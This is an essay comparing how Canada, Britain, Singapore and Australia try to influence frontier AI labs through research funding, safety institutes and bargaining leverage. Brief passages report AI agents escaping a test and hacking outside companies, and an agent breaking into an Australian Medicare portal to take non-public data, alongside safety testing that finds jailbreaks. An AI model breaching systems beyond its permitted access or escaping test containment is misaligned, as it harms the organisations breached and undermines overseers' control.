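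If the guardrail works, a government could use it to check agents that it buys from American companies. That would be useful even if the companies ignored the guardrail, but the companies themselves would change only if they adopted it. Ottawa does not control LawZero, but LawZero would probably not be in Montreal without decades of public funding for Bengio's laboratory.

### Singapore

In 2022 Singapore's government put S$50 million into a Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University, and in 2024 it made the centre the country's AI Safety Institute. No country in this comparison has connected research funding and safety testing more directly, since the government gave the job of safety testing to the same group it had funded to do research.

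Singapore drew on its local strengths when it led an international exercise that tested models in ten languages, including Malay, Cantonese and Telugu. The Canadian AI Safety Institute took part. The testers found that safeguards were often somewhat weaker outside English. They didn't need a lab's permission because they used two models that were already public, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2. Labs have a commercial reason to read such results because they sell in those languages, but an institute working this way can test a model only after its public release.

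### How much did earlier talent funding supply?

None of these institutes publishes a list of staff with their training and past grants, so only individual cases can be traced. The connection is clear in Canada, where the two researchers who direct the institute's programme at CIFAR, Catherine Régis at Mila and Nicolas Papernot at the Vector Institute, both hold Canada CIFAR AI Chairs. Without the talent strategy, the government would have had to find such people and create the organisation to fund them. The money paid for the research side of an institute but not for a testing team.

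The connection is weaker in Britain. The government funded Gal's Turing AI Fellowship at Oxford, and some of the 1,000 doctoral students it began funding in 2019 may now be on the staff. But three of the five leaders in the table had worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Britain could recruit Irving because DeepMind employed him in London, so hosting a foreign-owned lab gave the government an expert on how such labs work.

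David Krueger trained at Mila, taught at Cambridge, served as a research director on the British institute's founding team and then returned to Montreal as a professor. By the usual measures, Canada lost him and then regained him, but while he was away he helped build the institute that Canada's own now relies on.

Ordinary doctoral funding may matter more for replacing staff than for finding leaders. If an institute has 100 technical staff who stay for an average of three years, an illustrative figure that fits a "tour of duty", it has to hire about 33 people a year. Britain's 2019 programme was meant to produce roughly 200 doctoral graduates a year, so an institute that hired only from it would need about a sixth of them. Hiring from abroad would reduce that share, but many security clearances require at least two years of recent residence in Britain, which favours people who studied there.

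### Where safety researchers work

Talent strategies fund AI research in general, and very little of it concerns safety. Stephen McAleese estimated in 2025 that about 600 people worldwide worked full-time on technical AI safety, with another 500 on policy and other work. That is about one technical safety researcher for every 43 authors at that year's NeurIPS conference. The count depends on what qualifies as safety work, and the field has grown since. Even so, the British institute, with more than 100 technical staff, is probably one of the largest employers in the field.

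The labs are the institute's main competitors for safety researchers. Two Toronto professors with Canada CIFAR AI Chairs, David Duvenaud and Roger Grosse, went to Anthropic to work on safety. Duvenaud led a team there that tested the company's models. He then returned to his university, so Canada regained a researcher who had done safety testing inside a frontier lab. Nobody has published how many others leave or return.

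In *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs*, Kevin Frazier and Bharat Chandar (2026), who chose to stay at universities, argue that losing academics to AI companies threatens society's ability to govern AI. They describe colleagues leaving Stanford and Texas for companies whose staff use models months ahead of those the public can see. They write that agents at OpenAI do the equivalent of 3.1 days of work for each day of human labour. If that is right, an outside tester without the same tools falls behind even with equal skill, and access to unreleased models helps keep testers competent as well as informed.

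Irving's *Reflections on AISI* (2026) gives a reason for hope. When he left DeepMind for government, he assumed that most useful safety research had to happen inside labs, which he now calls "a bad take". Some work does need a lab's full access to its largest models, but he thinks lab researchers tend to pursue a narrow range of approaches, which leaves a lot for others to try. His own next step was less encouraging for Britain, since he was leaving for family reasons to start a non-profit near San Francisco. He would continue in safety research but work with the British government only as an adviser.

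### Do labs open the door out of goodwill or need?

All of the British institute's access depends on agreements that a company could end. Labs also choose what to share, and so far they have not shared how they train their models. Even a lab that wants to give access must follow US government orders, such as the June 2026 order on foreign access to Anthropic's models. The institute was running Mythos 5 by late July, so the US government had either let the order lapse or chosen not to apply it to the institute.

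The opposing argument is that labs want the testing because few people can do it well. The case of the dismissed vulnerabilities supports this, and so does Anthropic's choice in April to let Britain test Mythos Preview. If goodwill towards allied governments had been enough, Canada and Australia would have been obvious candidates too, since both have safety institutes and belong to Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance that includes Britain and the United States. The most obvious difference was that Britain had a large team with a record of finding flaws. It also had a head start of a year or more, and Anthropic already knew the British staff, so skill was probably not the only reason.

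The American centre is evidence against the view that expertise earns access. It will receive about $10 million this year, roughly a ninth of the British budget. Yet it has agreements with five labs and has run more than 40 evaluations, some of unreleased models, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models from five major labs*. A small team evidently gets access if its government can regulate the company. Britain has to compensate for weaker legal power with better testers, and a country with neither, such as Canada, mostly tests models that are already public.

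Labs also have other testers. Anthropic lists the American centre and the non-profit METR alongside the British institute, and OpenAI uses Irregular. If the British institute closed, the labs would lose some expertise and political cover, but they could still get their models tested.

The documented cases all concern flaws that a lab was glad to know about. Fixing a jailbreak before release protects the company from embarrassment and lawsuits, so the lab and the testers both want it fixed. There is no public case of the institute's findings leading a lab to cancel or delay a model it wanted to sell. Expertise may be enough to persuade labs to give testers access, but it has not yet been shown to make a lab follow advice that would seriously hurt its business. For that, a government would need the legal power to require testing, or control over something else the lab doesn't want to lose.

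## Can individual scientists carry influence for the country that trained them?

Some scientists have tried to persuade labs and governments to put safety ahead of profit, and several of the best known built their careers with Canadian public funding. Of these, Geoffrey Hinton left for Google and later spoke out about the dangers of AI, Yoshua Bengio stayed at a public university, Richard Sutton worked for a foreign lab from Edmonton, and Ilya Sutskever moved to the United States and co-founded OpenAI.

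These four make the case for funding talent look as strong as possible because they were chosen after they became famous. Canada's main science funder supports thousands of researchers, very few of whom ever address the United Nations.

### Who paid for the four careers

Canada trained only two of the four scientists. Hinton studied in Britain and Sutton in the United States, and Canada later paid to recruit and keep them.

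| | Doctorate | Canadian public support | Main lab employers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hinton | Edinburgh, 1978 | Federal research grants, 1986–2017; CIFAR fellowship from 1987 | Google |
| Bengio | McGill, 1991 | University post from 1993; CIFAR programme from 2004 | None |
| Sutton | Massachusetts, 1984 | Alberta research chair from 2003 | DeepMind |
| Sutskever | Toronto | Studied in Hinton's publicly funded laboratory | Google, OpenAI, Safe Superintelligence |

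Hinton told CIFAR that he came to Canada partly because the institute had offered him a fellowship. According to a profile in Toronto Life, he also came because he disliked the military funding behind most American AI research, and because he and his wife planned to adopt children from South America and didn't want to raise them in a country involved in a Latin American war. In 1998 he left Canada and spent three years in London setting up the neuroscience unit where two of DeepMind's founders later met.

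Canadian money mattered most when few others would pay. The federal research council NSERC supported Hinton for 31 years while he worked on neural networks, the technique behind today's AI. In 2004 he, Bengio and others persuaded CIFAR to start a programme on the subject. Its summer school has more than 2,700 alumni (Sandusky, 2024, *Long-time CIFAR Fellow Geoffrey Hinton awarded 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics*).

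When Alberta recruited Sutton, the province's research agency gave him C$600,000 a year for five years, and his university added about C$540,000 a year, according to iCORE's *Reinforcement Learning and Artificial Intelligence*. The provincial grant alone was almost four times the maximum cost of a Canada CIFAR AI Chair today, before adjusting for inflation. Sutton also had personal reasons to leave the United States, and told Kennedy-Glans (2023), in *Edmonton AI guru Rich Sutton has lost his DeepMind*, that George W. Bush's wars were the deciding factor.

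According to the University of Alberta's *DeepMind is ready and set to go*, Sutton was DeepMind's first adviser, and its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, called Sutton's base in Edmonton "the obvious choice" for a first foreign office. When DeepMind closed the office, it offered to keep its 27 people if they moved to another site. Snyder (2023) reported in *AI pioneer eyes new Alberta-based venture after parting ways with Google’s DeepMind* that Sutton instead left Google and kept his professorship. He has since co-founded a start-up, Oak Lab, in Toronto.

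Sutskever came to Canada as a teenager and took all three of his degrees in Toronto, according to the University of Toronto's *Ilya Sutskever, a leader in AI and its responsible development*. In 2012 he, Hinton and another student, Alex Krizhevsky, built AlexNet, an image-recognition program so much better than its rivals that it set off the current boom in AI. NSERC was funding Hinton's research at the time, so Canadian taxpayers paid for part of the work.

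By Dahl's test, Sutskever has probably had more influence over a frontier lab than anyone else who trained in Canada. He co-founded OpenAI in 2015 and led its research while it developed the models behind ChatGPT. In November 2023 he and three other board members dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Canada had no part in any of this. Canadian funding helped keep neural-network research alive, which changed what the labs could build, but it gave Canada no say in their decisions about what to build.

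### Reports, speeches and laws

Bengio got his best-known public role from the British government, which commissioned the International AI Safety Report after its AI summit in November 2023 and chose him to chair it. When the 2026 edition came out, he said that several of its concerns had been purely theoretical a year earlier, according to Transformer's *The ball is in policymakers' hands* (2026). Because the report summarises evidence and makes no policy recommendations, governments that disagree can accept it more easily, but any effect it has is hard to trace. No lab has publicly credited it with a particular decision.

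Bengio's clearest effect on the labs came through European law. The EU's AI Act called for a code of practice on how developers of general-purpose models should meet their obligations, and Bengio chaired one of the expert groups that drafted it in 2024 and 2025. Meta refused to sign the finished code, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, largely because the law already bound them and the code gave them a simpler way to show that they complied. Another expert could have chaired the group, so Bengio's own influence was probably on the code's wording.

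Hinton and Bengio have also supported particular bills, with mixed results.

| Bill | Supporters | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SB 1047, California | Hinton and Bengio | Passed by legislators, then vetoed by the governor in September 2024 |
| Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, Canada | Bengio | Lapsed in January 2025 |
| RAISE Act, New York | Hinton and Bengio | Became law in December 2025, after the governor negotiated changes |

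The California bill would have made developers of the largest models take precautions against catastrophic harm. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and so did Fei-Fei Li, whose scientific standing is comparable to Bengio's. After vetoing the bill, Governor Gavin Newsom took advice from a panel that Li helped to lead, and he signed a milder law in 2025. Support from famous scientists may have helped the bill through the legislature, but legislators and governors can usually find a famous scientist on either side.

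In May 2023 Hinton left Google so that he could discuss the dangers of AI without worrying about the effect on the company. Later that month he, Bengio, Altman, Hassabis and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Britain held its summit six months later. The order of events fits Dahl's check on timing, but the British prime minister had also heard directly from the heads of the labs, so Hinton was one of several possible influences on him.

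In March 2026 the 40 members of a new UN scientific panel on AI elected Yoshua Bengio as a co-chair. The UN referred to him as "Yoshua Bengio of Canada," but members serve in a personal capacity, so the Canadian government can't instruct him. The United States had insisted on a recorded vote before the General Assembly appointed the panel, according to UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*.

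Six months later Bengio briefed the UN Security Council, where Canada has no seat. In the text he published as *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*, he made several specific requests:

- Developers should have to show independent experts that a system is safe to train and safe to deploy.
- Governments should license frontier AI as they license medicines and aircraft, and require liability insurance.
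- Countries should agree on what counts as an AI incident and share a system for reporting them.

At the same meeting, Altman asked for rapid incident reporting and common standards for assessing risk, and Amodei proposed ways for states to evaluate frontier systems, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Bengio wrote afterwards that their speeches were very similar to his.

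That could be a sign of his influence, but a security incident at OpenAI is a simpler explanation. Two months earlier, the company had revealed that its own agents had escaped a test and hacked at least two outside companies. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman said soon afterwards that the industry might have to pace its development, so the incident could have changed his mind without any influence from Montreal. The US government, which has more power over the labs than anyone else at the meeting, rejected international controls there, according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026).

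### Pressure from inside the labs

Employees can have a lot of influence over a lab when they threaten to leave together. After OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in 2023, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees signed a letter saying they might move to Microsoft. Sutskever, who had just voted to remove Altman, signed it too. Altman returned to the company within five days of his dismissal.

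In "Pacing the Frontier", a letter published on 28 July 2026, lab employees asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to deliberately slow automated AI development, but they made no such threat. More than 1,200 people had signed it a day later (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). By 2 August there were 1,324 signatories, including Amodei, Sutskever and OpenAI's chief scientist (Willison, 2026, *Open letters about AI development*).

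A letter puts little pressure on lab leaders who sign it themselves. Its main use may be to show the US government that the labs would accept limits if their rivals had to as well. The American position at the UN two months later was a poor sign, although a government can reject international controls and still support work on narrower tools.

Staff have had a harder time opposing something their employers want. Nearly a thousand people at Google and OpenAI signed another letter urging the companies to resist military pressure to loosen restrictions on AI. Both companies were negotiating at the time to accept an arrangement that Anthropic had refused, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*.

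Resignations attract more attention than letters. On 9 September 2026 Jacob Coxon left Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction. Others had left labs with similar warnings, but this time important staff who remained at Anthropic publicly agreed (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). *Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that public concern rose sharply within days and that the heads of frontier labs called for a slowdown. Coxon probably affected the timing of those calls, but the hacking incidents and the July letter had come first, so it is hard to say how much else he changed.

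In October Bengio tried to persuade more people to leave. He addressed *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026) to the researchers he had trained and those who had learned from his work. He conceded that people inside the labs have far more information and resources than outsiders, but argued that their safety work was not slowing the race enough. The events of 2023 suggest that a mass departure could force a lab to change course. If only a few dozen people left, though, the lab might lose those most likely to argue for caution without changing course.

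Nationality seems to have played almost no part in this. The July signatories appealed to the US government because it governs most of the labs, and they signed as employees of particular companies. Nobody has published where they were born or educated. Joe Benton, who earned his doctorate at Oxford, wrote in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026) that he was joining the American non-profit METR rather than the British institute.

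Many of Bengio's former students now work in industry, and they may take his warning more seriously than a stranger would. But any such loyalty would be to their teacher, and the Canadian government could not use it for other purposes.

### Whose influence is it?

These cases suggest that a state can neither direct a famous scientist's influence nor count on it. Hinton, Bengio and Sutton have each served as the leading scientific adviser to one of the three institutes in Canada's federal strategy. Hinton and Bengio have warned of catastrophe and supported regulation. Sutton says that calls to pause AI, impose safety requirements or restrict computing power come from fear and amount to "centralized control" (Hemmadi, 2025, *Sutton warns of risk of 'centralized control of AI'*). The Canadian government has therefore funded prominent advocates on both sides of the regulation debate.

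Canada also had to wait a long time. Hinton, now in his late seventies, received his first NSERC grant in 1986 and left Google to speak out in 2023, 37 years later. On the same timeline, a government that began funding professors in 2017 in the hope of having another Hinton might expect one in the 2050s, if it gets one at all.

The best argument for funding secure public posts is that they keep some experts independent of the labs, even if nobody can direct those experts. Bengio can ask governments to license AI companies without risking his salary. Britain could ask him to chair an international report partly because he didn't work for a lab or speak for a government, so Ottawa would make him less useful if it tried to use him as a spokesman. By contrast, Hinton felt he had to leave Google before he could speak freely. David Robinson, who worked on transparency in OpenAI's safety team, published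 his call for labs to run like nuclear plants when he quit, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*.

I think this reply is right, with two qualifications. Some staff publicly backed Coxon while still at Anthropic, so people inside a lab can sometimes criticise the industry. Bengio's history also shows that a secure post isn't enough to make a scientist speak out. He had been a professor for almost 30 years when ChatGPT appeared, and he now writes that until then he had played down colleagues' warnings because he wanted to go on doing work he loved. A public salary removes one motive for staying quiet, but not the wish to believe that one's work is harmless. Professors may also depend on companies for research money. DeepMind, for example, promised to fund AI programmes at the University of Alberta when it opened its Edmonton office.

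A scientist's independence also benefits countries that did not fund it. Bengio testified before a US Senate subcommittee in July 2023, and American senators could use his advice as easily as Canadian ministers could.

### The Canadian bill that failed

Canada had its best chance to use its scientists' reputation when it tried to pass its own AI law. In June 2022 the government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act as part of Bill C-27, a larger privacy bill. The act would have required companies to assess and reduce the risks of "high-impact" AI systems, with fines of up to C$25 million or 5 percent of global revenue for the worst offences. It left the definition of "high-impact" to later regulations. ChatGPT came out five months after the bill was introduced, and in late 2023 the minister proposed amendments to cover general-purpose systems.

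Bengio was among dozens of researchers and entrepreneurs who signed an open letter in April 2023 urging politicians to pass the act, and he gave evidence to the House of Commons industry committee in February 2024. Some businesses feared that the act would drive investment away. Civil-society groups complained that the government had barely consulted anyone and that it wanted the department that promotes the AI industry to enforce the act. The committee was still working on the bill on 6 January 2025, when Justin Trudeau announced that he would resign as prime minister and suspended Parliament, which ended the bill.

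The political crisis that ended the bill had nothing to do with AI, and Bengio can't fairly be blamed for it. But the government had already had 31 months to pass the bill, and it could have separated the AI provisions from the privacy reform if it had thought them urgent. It did neither, even though Bengio, one of the field's founders, lived in Montreal and publicly supported the act. Trudeau's successor, Mark Carney, did not revive the act, and his AI minister, Evan Solomon, said in June 2025 that Canada had put too much emphasis on warnings and regulation.

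Bengio's reputation could have helped get the act through Parliament or improved its text, but foreign labs would have obeyed it only to keep selling in Canada.

The Canadian government has listened to its scientists more readily when they asked for money. Hinton and other researchers advised it on the national AI strategy in 2016, and the government funded it the following year. In October 2026, Bengio wrote that Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to his non-profit, LawZero.

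That same month Carney appointed Bengio to a new council on AI alongside 12 others, including investors and a former chief financial officer of Google. Neither Hinton nor Sutton is a member. The council will advise on making AI safer, but also on speeding up its adoption and supporting national champions. According to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Prime Minister Carney launches new National Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), ministers and their departments will remain accountable for policy decisions.

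## What can middle powers bargain with, and does talent strengthen their hand?

A government can't order its famous scientists to press its case, so a country that wants a lab to change course usually has to bargain. Several assets that middle powers count as leverage prove weak when used.

### What makes something leverage

An asset gives a country leverage if the other side, a lab or its government, needs it, can't quickly replace it, and believes the country might really withhold it. As a rough rule, the other side gives in when

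q × L × t > C

Here q is the probability the other side assigns to the country carrying out its threat. L is what the other side would lose each month without the asset, t is the number of months it would need to find a replacement, and C is what it would lose by doing what the country asks.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a lab would lose $50 million a month and need ten months to find a replacement. If it sees a 20 percent chance that the country will act, its expected loss is $100 million, and it should accept any demand that costs less. If the lab could switch to another supplier after one month, its expected loss would fall to $10 million. The expected loss would also be $10 million if replacement still took ten months but the lab put the chance at 2 percent.

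China met all three conditions in October 2025, when it announced sweeping controls on rare earth exports. It processes about 90 percent of the world's rare earths, which are used in motors, magnets and chipmaking equipment. Within a month, the United States had agreed to suspend, for one year, a rule that extended its export restrictions to the subsidiaries of blacklisted companies.

Japan had less success against South Korea. In July 2019, during a dispute over wartime forced labour, it tightened exports of three chemicals that Korean chipmakers bought mostly from Japan. Korean companies found other suppliers and made more of the chemicals at home, and their factories kept running. Japan lifted the restrictions in 2023, after a new Korean president offered to settle the labour dispute. Using a chokepoint gives customers a reason to find other suppliers, and by 2023 Japanese firms had lost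 much of their Korean business in one of the chemicals, hydrogen fluoride.

The other side can also retaliate. In March 2025 the Canadian province of Ontario responded to US tariffs by putting a 25 percent surcharge on the electricity it sells to three American states. President Trump threatened to double the tariffs on Canadian steel and aluminium, and Ontario suspended the surcharge a day after imposing it. Trump then dropped the increase, leaving Ontario roughly where it had started.

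### How the main assets score

| Asset | Does the other side need it? | Time to replace it | Would the country withhold it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dutch chipmaking machines | Yes, for every leading AI chip | Many years | Very unlikely against the United States |
| South Korean memory chips | Yes | Years | Unlikely |
| Gulf energy, money and sites | Yes, while American power is short | Months to a few years | Possibly, at the cost of its own chip supply |
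| Access to the EU market | Yes | No substitute of that size | Yes, and the law provides for it |
| British testing expertise | Partly | Months | Unlikely |
| Researchers | Yes | Depends on how many the country supplies | Almost impossible in a democracy |

The Netherlands has the strongest asset of any middle power. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on advanced chips. But Dutch governments have used this position mainly to support American policy. Under US pressure, they have never let ASML ship these machines to China, and in 2023 they began requiring licences for some older models too. There is no public record of them asking for anything on AI in return.

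A Dutch threat against the United States would be hard to believe. ASML makes the light sources for its machines in San Diego, and American export rules cover some equipment that foreign companies build with American technology, as Brookings points out. The Netherlands also relies on the United States for its defence.

South Korea is in a similar position with high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor in almost every leading AI chip. SK hynix and Samsung make most of it, and the third large maker, the American company Micron, could not replace them within a year or two. But a ban on shipments would immediately hurt Korean companies, because Nvidia is one of SK hynix's most important customers and chips are South Korea's largest export.

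Analysts disagree about whether to use such assets openly. Brookings advises Europe, Japan and South Korea not to use them to apply pressure, because Washington could respond by attaching conditions to chip exports and cloud contracts or by using its security relationships. Leicht wants middle powers to use their bottlenecks aggressively and to negotiate together. The choice depends mainly on how far Washington would retaliate, and the Ontario episode supports Brookings's caution. Even if a country never makes an explicit threat, its assets have some value, because the United States has a reason not to cut off a country that supplies its chip industry. That protects the country's access to AI but gives it no say over how a lab builds its models.

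Market access is the only asset in the table that governments have used directly against a frontier lab with clear results. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy and reopened it four weeks later, after adding an age check, a fuller privacy notice and a form that let Europeans opt out of having their data used for training. Italy was a modest market, but other European regulators had started looking into the same questions, so OpenAI stood to lose much more.

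The EU's AI Act makes this kind of pressure a routine legal power. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand access to a general-purpose model, fine its developer up to 3 percent of worldwide revenue and, in serious cases, order the model off the market. A lab can respond by keeping its models out of the EU. In 2024 Meta declined to release a new group of models there, complaining of unpredictable rules, and European companies went without them.

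The American government can also defend its companies. Canada planned to collect a 3 percent tax on the digital revenue of large technology firms starting 30 June 2025. Trump broke off trade talks over the tax on 27 June, and Canada dropped it two days later, without the firms having to threaten anything themselves.

### Why a country can't withhold its researchers

Frontier labs badly need good researchers, but a democratic government generally can't bargain by threatening to withhold the people whose doctorates it funded. Canada's constitution gives every citizen the right to leave the country, and most democracies protect the same right. A Canadian minister could not tell OpenAI that the country's graduates would stop coming unless the company changed its safety policy.

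Governments with fewer such limits can do more. The Information reported in 2025 that some staff at DeepSeek, the Chinese AI company, could no longer travel abroad freely. China also supplies enough people for a restriction to hurt, since more than a third of the US-based authors in the Carnegie Endowment's count earned their first degrees in China. Even if all the South Koreans abroad in the same count had worked in the United States, they would have made up less than 4 percent of the authors there, and American employers could have replaced most of them from elsewhere.

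Withholding future researchers would take even longer to work. If a country stopped funding doctorates, its own universities would suffer immediately, but labs wouldn't notice for about five years. The country could withhold other research support, such as tax credits for foreign labs' local offices, but the labs can move those offices. Researchers can bargain for themselves, as OpenAI's staff did in 2023, but their home governments can't direct them.

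### Who received Claude Mythos Preview

The clearest recent contest over access concerned Mythos Preview, which Anthropic did not release to the public. The company offered it to selected organisations through Project Glasswing so that they could find and fix flaws in their software before attackers found them.

| 2026 | Who gained or lost access |
| --- | --- |
| April | About 50 organisations, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase; Britain's AI Security Institute as a tester |
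| 2 June | About 150 more organisations in over 15 countries; Canada's cyber security centre and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, are among the additions |
| 12 June | The US government bars foreign nationals from two newer models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Anthropic suspends them for everyone |
| 26 June | The US government lets some "trusted partners" have Mythos 5 |
| July | The US government lifts its controls on Fable 5 |
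| September | Mythos 5.1 goes to approved partners but not to the British institute before release; ENISA starts testing Mythos 5 |

Anthropic chose partners mostly by how much damage an attack on them would do. For most of them, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people, and each had to meet its security requirements, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). It expanded the project in June after weeks of work with the first partners, the security industry and the US government. These rules favoured companies that maintain widely used software or critical infrastructure, and a country's strength in AI research counted for little. British financial firms were next in line for access in April, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans to Bring Mythos to UK Banks Within the Next Week* (2026). A small number of unnamed Indian organisations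 joined in June, according to Free Press Journal's *Few Indian Entities Get Access To Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* (2026).

Canada waited a long time for access despite its scientific reputation, and no Canadian department or company was on the first list. The Logic reported that Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, would not say whether he had asked for access when he met Anthropic. The EU also had trouble getting access, despite a market of about 450 million people and the strictest AI law in the world. In April it was still waiting, while Britain, which has no comparable law, had tested the model and acted on the results, according to The Decoder. ENISA was among the June additions, after weeks of worry that Europe had fallen behind (CPO Magazine describes a meeting where the bloc's banks were urged to spend far more on security). At that stage, Britain had gained more from its testing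 skill than the EU had from its market size, perhaps because the Commission's powers did not start until August and Anthropic was not selling the model to the public.

Britain's advantage proved less secure than it looked. Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without first giving it to the British institute, though comparable American organisations did get it, according to TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. Anthropic has not explained why. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* describes fears of a "protectionist" trend among American developers. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a British policy organisation, expects the trend to continue because Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, considers the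 exclusion a loss for safety because the British institute has more capacity than its American counterpart.

The British government replied that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release only a week earlier. One withheld model doesn't prove a change of policy, but it does show that the institute gave Britain little leverage in this case. Anthropic could get its model tested by Americans, and Britain had nothing to withhold in return that would hurt the company. The campaigner Ed Newton-Rex concluded that governments should make independent testing mandatory, so that the law would guarantee access.

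Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, said on 14 June that Washington's order that month showed the danger of relying on a few American suppliers, Fortune (2026) reported. Two weeks after the order, Washington relaxed it for "trusted partners", according to CNA's *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos to 'trusted partners'* (2026). Complaints from allies may have helped, but a simpler explanation is that the order had also cut off Anthropic's American customers, because the company could not check users' nationality in real time.

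Some governments consider access to frontier models less important. The Australian government told its agencies that they did not need the most advanced models to stay protected and should fix basic security weaknesses first, according to iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI*. A government that can do without a model is harder to pressure. However, the advice covers defence against hackers and has little bearing on economic uses, where Leicht expects small differences between models to matter most.

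### The Medicare breach

Australia soon had a more direct reason to want something from a lab. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent that lacked the usual safeguards of a public model was researching medical spending. It tried and failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, then hacked into a portal that publishes statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data.

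Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from documents tabled in parliament.

| Date | Event | Days since the breach |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 19 June | The agent breaks in | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the incident, after a review of billions of runs | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public tip-off address at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
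| 11 September | The agency's staff notice the email in a daily check | 84 |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of it | About 92 |

OpenAI told the agency that it had found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, personal information or passwords. Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, called the direct effects minor but told Sam Altman that the incident was completely unacceptable.

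The government had not detected the break-in and depended on OpenAI to report it. Nearly a month of the delay came after OpenAI had documented the incident, and no Australian law set a deadline that clearly applied. After the email arrived, the government took nine days to inform the prime minister's office. Better security monitoring would have helped more than another AI professor, because the staff who needed to act worked in an agency's security team.

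In November the Australian government announced plans for a dedicated AI safety regulator. It could penalise companies that fail to report incidents rapidly or refuse independent checks of their models, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Officials also accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review, including work on a possible offence of failing to prevent an AI model from causing harm. Legislation should follow in 2027. The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026) also describes closer scrutiny of data-centre approvals, which would let the government use sites as well as market access as leverage.

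The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where the plan's independent testers would come from. The government wants its AI Safety Institute to assess the models, so it will need people who can use the new powers. There is no public evidence yet that OpenAI has changed how it runs agents because of Australia's plans.

### Ottawa and OpenAI

Canada sought a change from OpenAI after a mass shooting killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, on 10 February 2026. OpenAI had banned the attacker from ChatGPT the previous June because of violent content but had not told the police.

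Solomon summoned OpenAI's senior staff to Ottawa two weeks after the killings. He left the meeting disappointed by the lack of concrete changes, and the justice minister threatened legislation (BetaKit, *OpenAI says it would have reported Tumbler Ridge shooter to police*). Two days after the meeting, OpenAI promised to refer more cases to the police and to get better at detecting banned users who return. Solomon complained that the promise lacked a detailed plan, and he did not rule out a new law (Global News, 2026).

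Solomon met Altman in early March. Solomon said Altman agreed to provide a report on new systems for identifying dangerous users and to review previously flagged cases under the new standard. BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting* reported that OpenAI confirmed the stronger referral criteria but did not specifically confirm the review of old cases.

This is the best evidence that Ottawa has influenced a frontier lab, but Ottawa's pressure doesn't account for the whole change. OpenAI wrote in its letter to Solomon that it had already changed its referral rules over the previous several months, so there was a real chance it would have acted without Canada. Public anger in a wealthy market would probably have led OpenAI to make some changes even without government pressure. Ottawa's threat of legislation probably made the changes faster and somewhat more detailed.

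Canadian AI researchers played no visible part in winning the concession. Their role came afterwards, when Solomon said he would ask the Canadian AI Safety Institute to examine OpenAI's model and advise his office, according to the broadcaster CKOM. A minister can get a promise by threatening a company, but needs technical experts to check whether the company has kept it.

### Four strategies

Leicht recommends that governments importing AI negotiate framework agreements with the main developers, covering the state's own use and setting guarantees for private companies. He distinguishes three risks. A supplier could raise prices or stop offering its full-strength model, which a country can guard against by being able to switch suppliers. A supplier could ration access when computing power is short, so a country should buy from several providers running in different places. A supplier could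 also cut the country off, so it needs some secure domestic infrastructure and a weaker model from an ally as a fallback.

Domestic experts can build the software that lets a hospital or ministry change models without starting again, and they can test whether the supplier is delivering the version the government paid for. But they can't make a supplier sign an agreement. Leicht thinks a technology agreement between Britain and the United States came closest to his model, but Washington suspended it in December 2025 over trade disputes that had little to do with AI.

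*In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* (Leicht, 2025) adds that a middle power will have to be both indispensable and trustworthy if the United States and China restrict their best models to a trusted circle. To be trusted, it would need hardened data centres and the ability to enforce export controls and prevent model theft. That makes security engineers more valuable to a government than additional machine-learning researchers.

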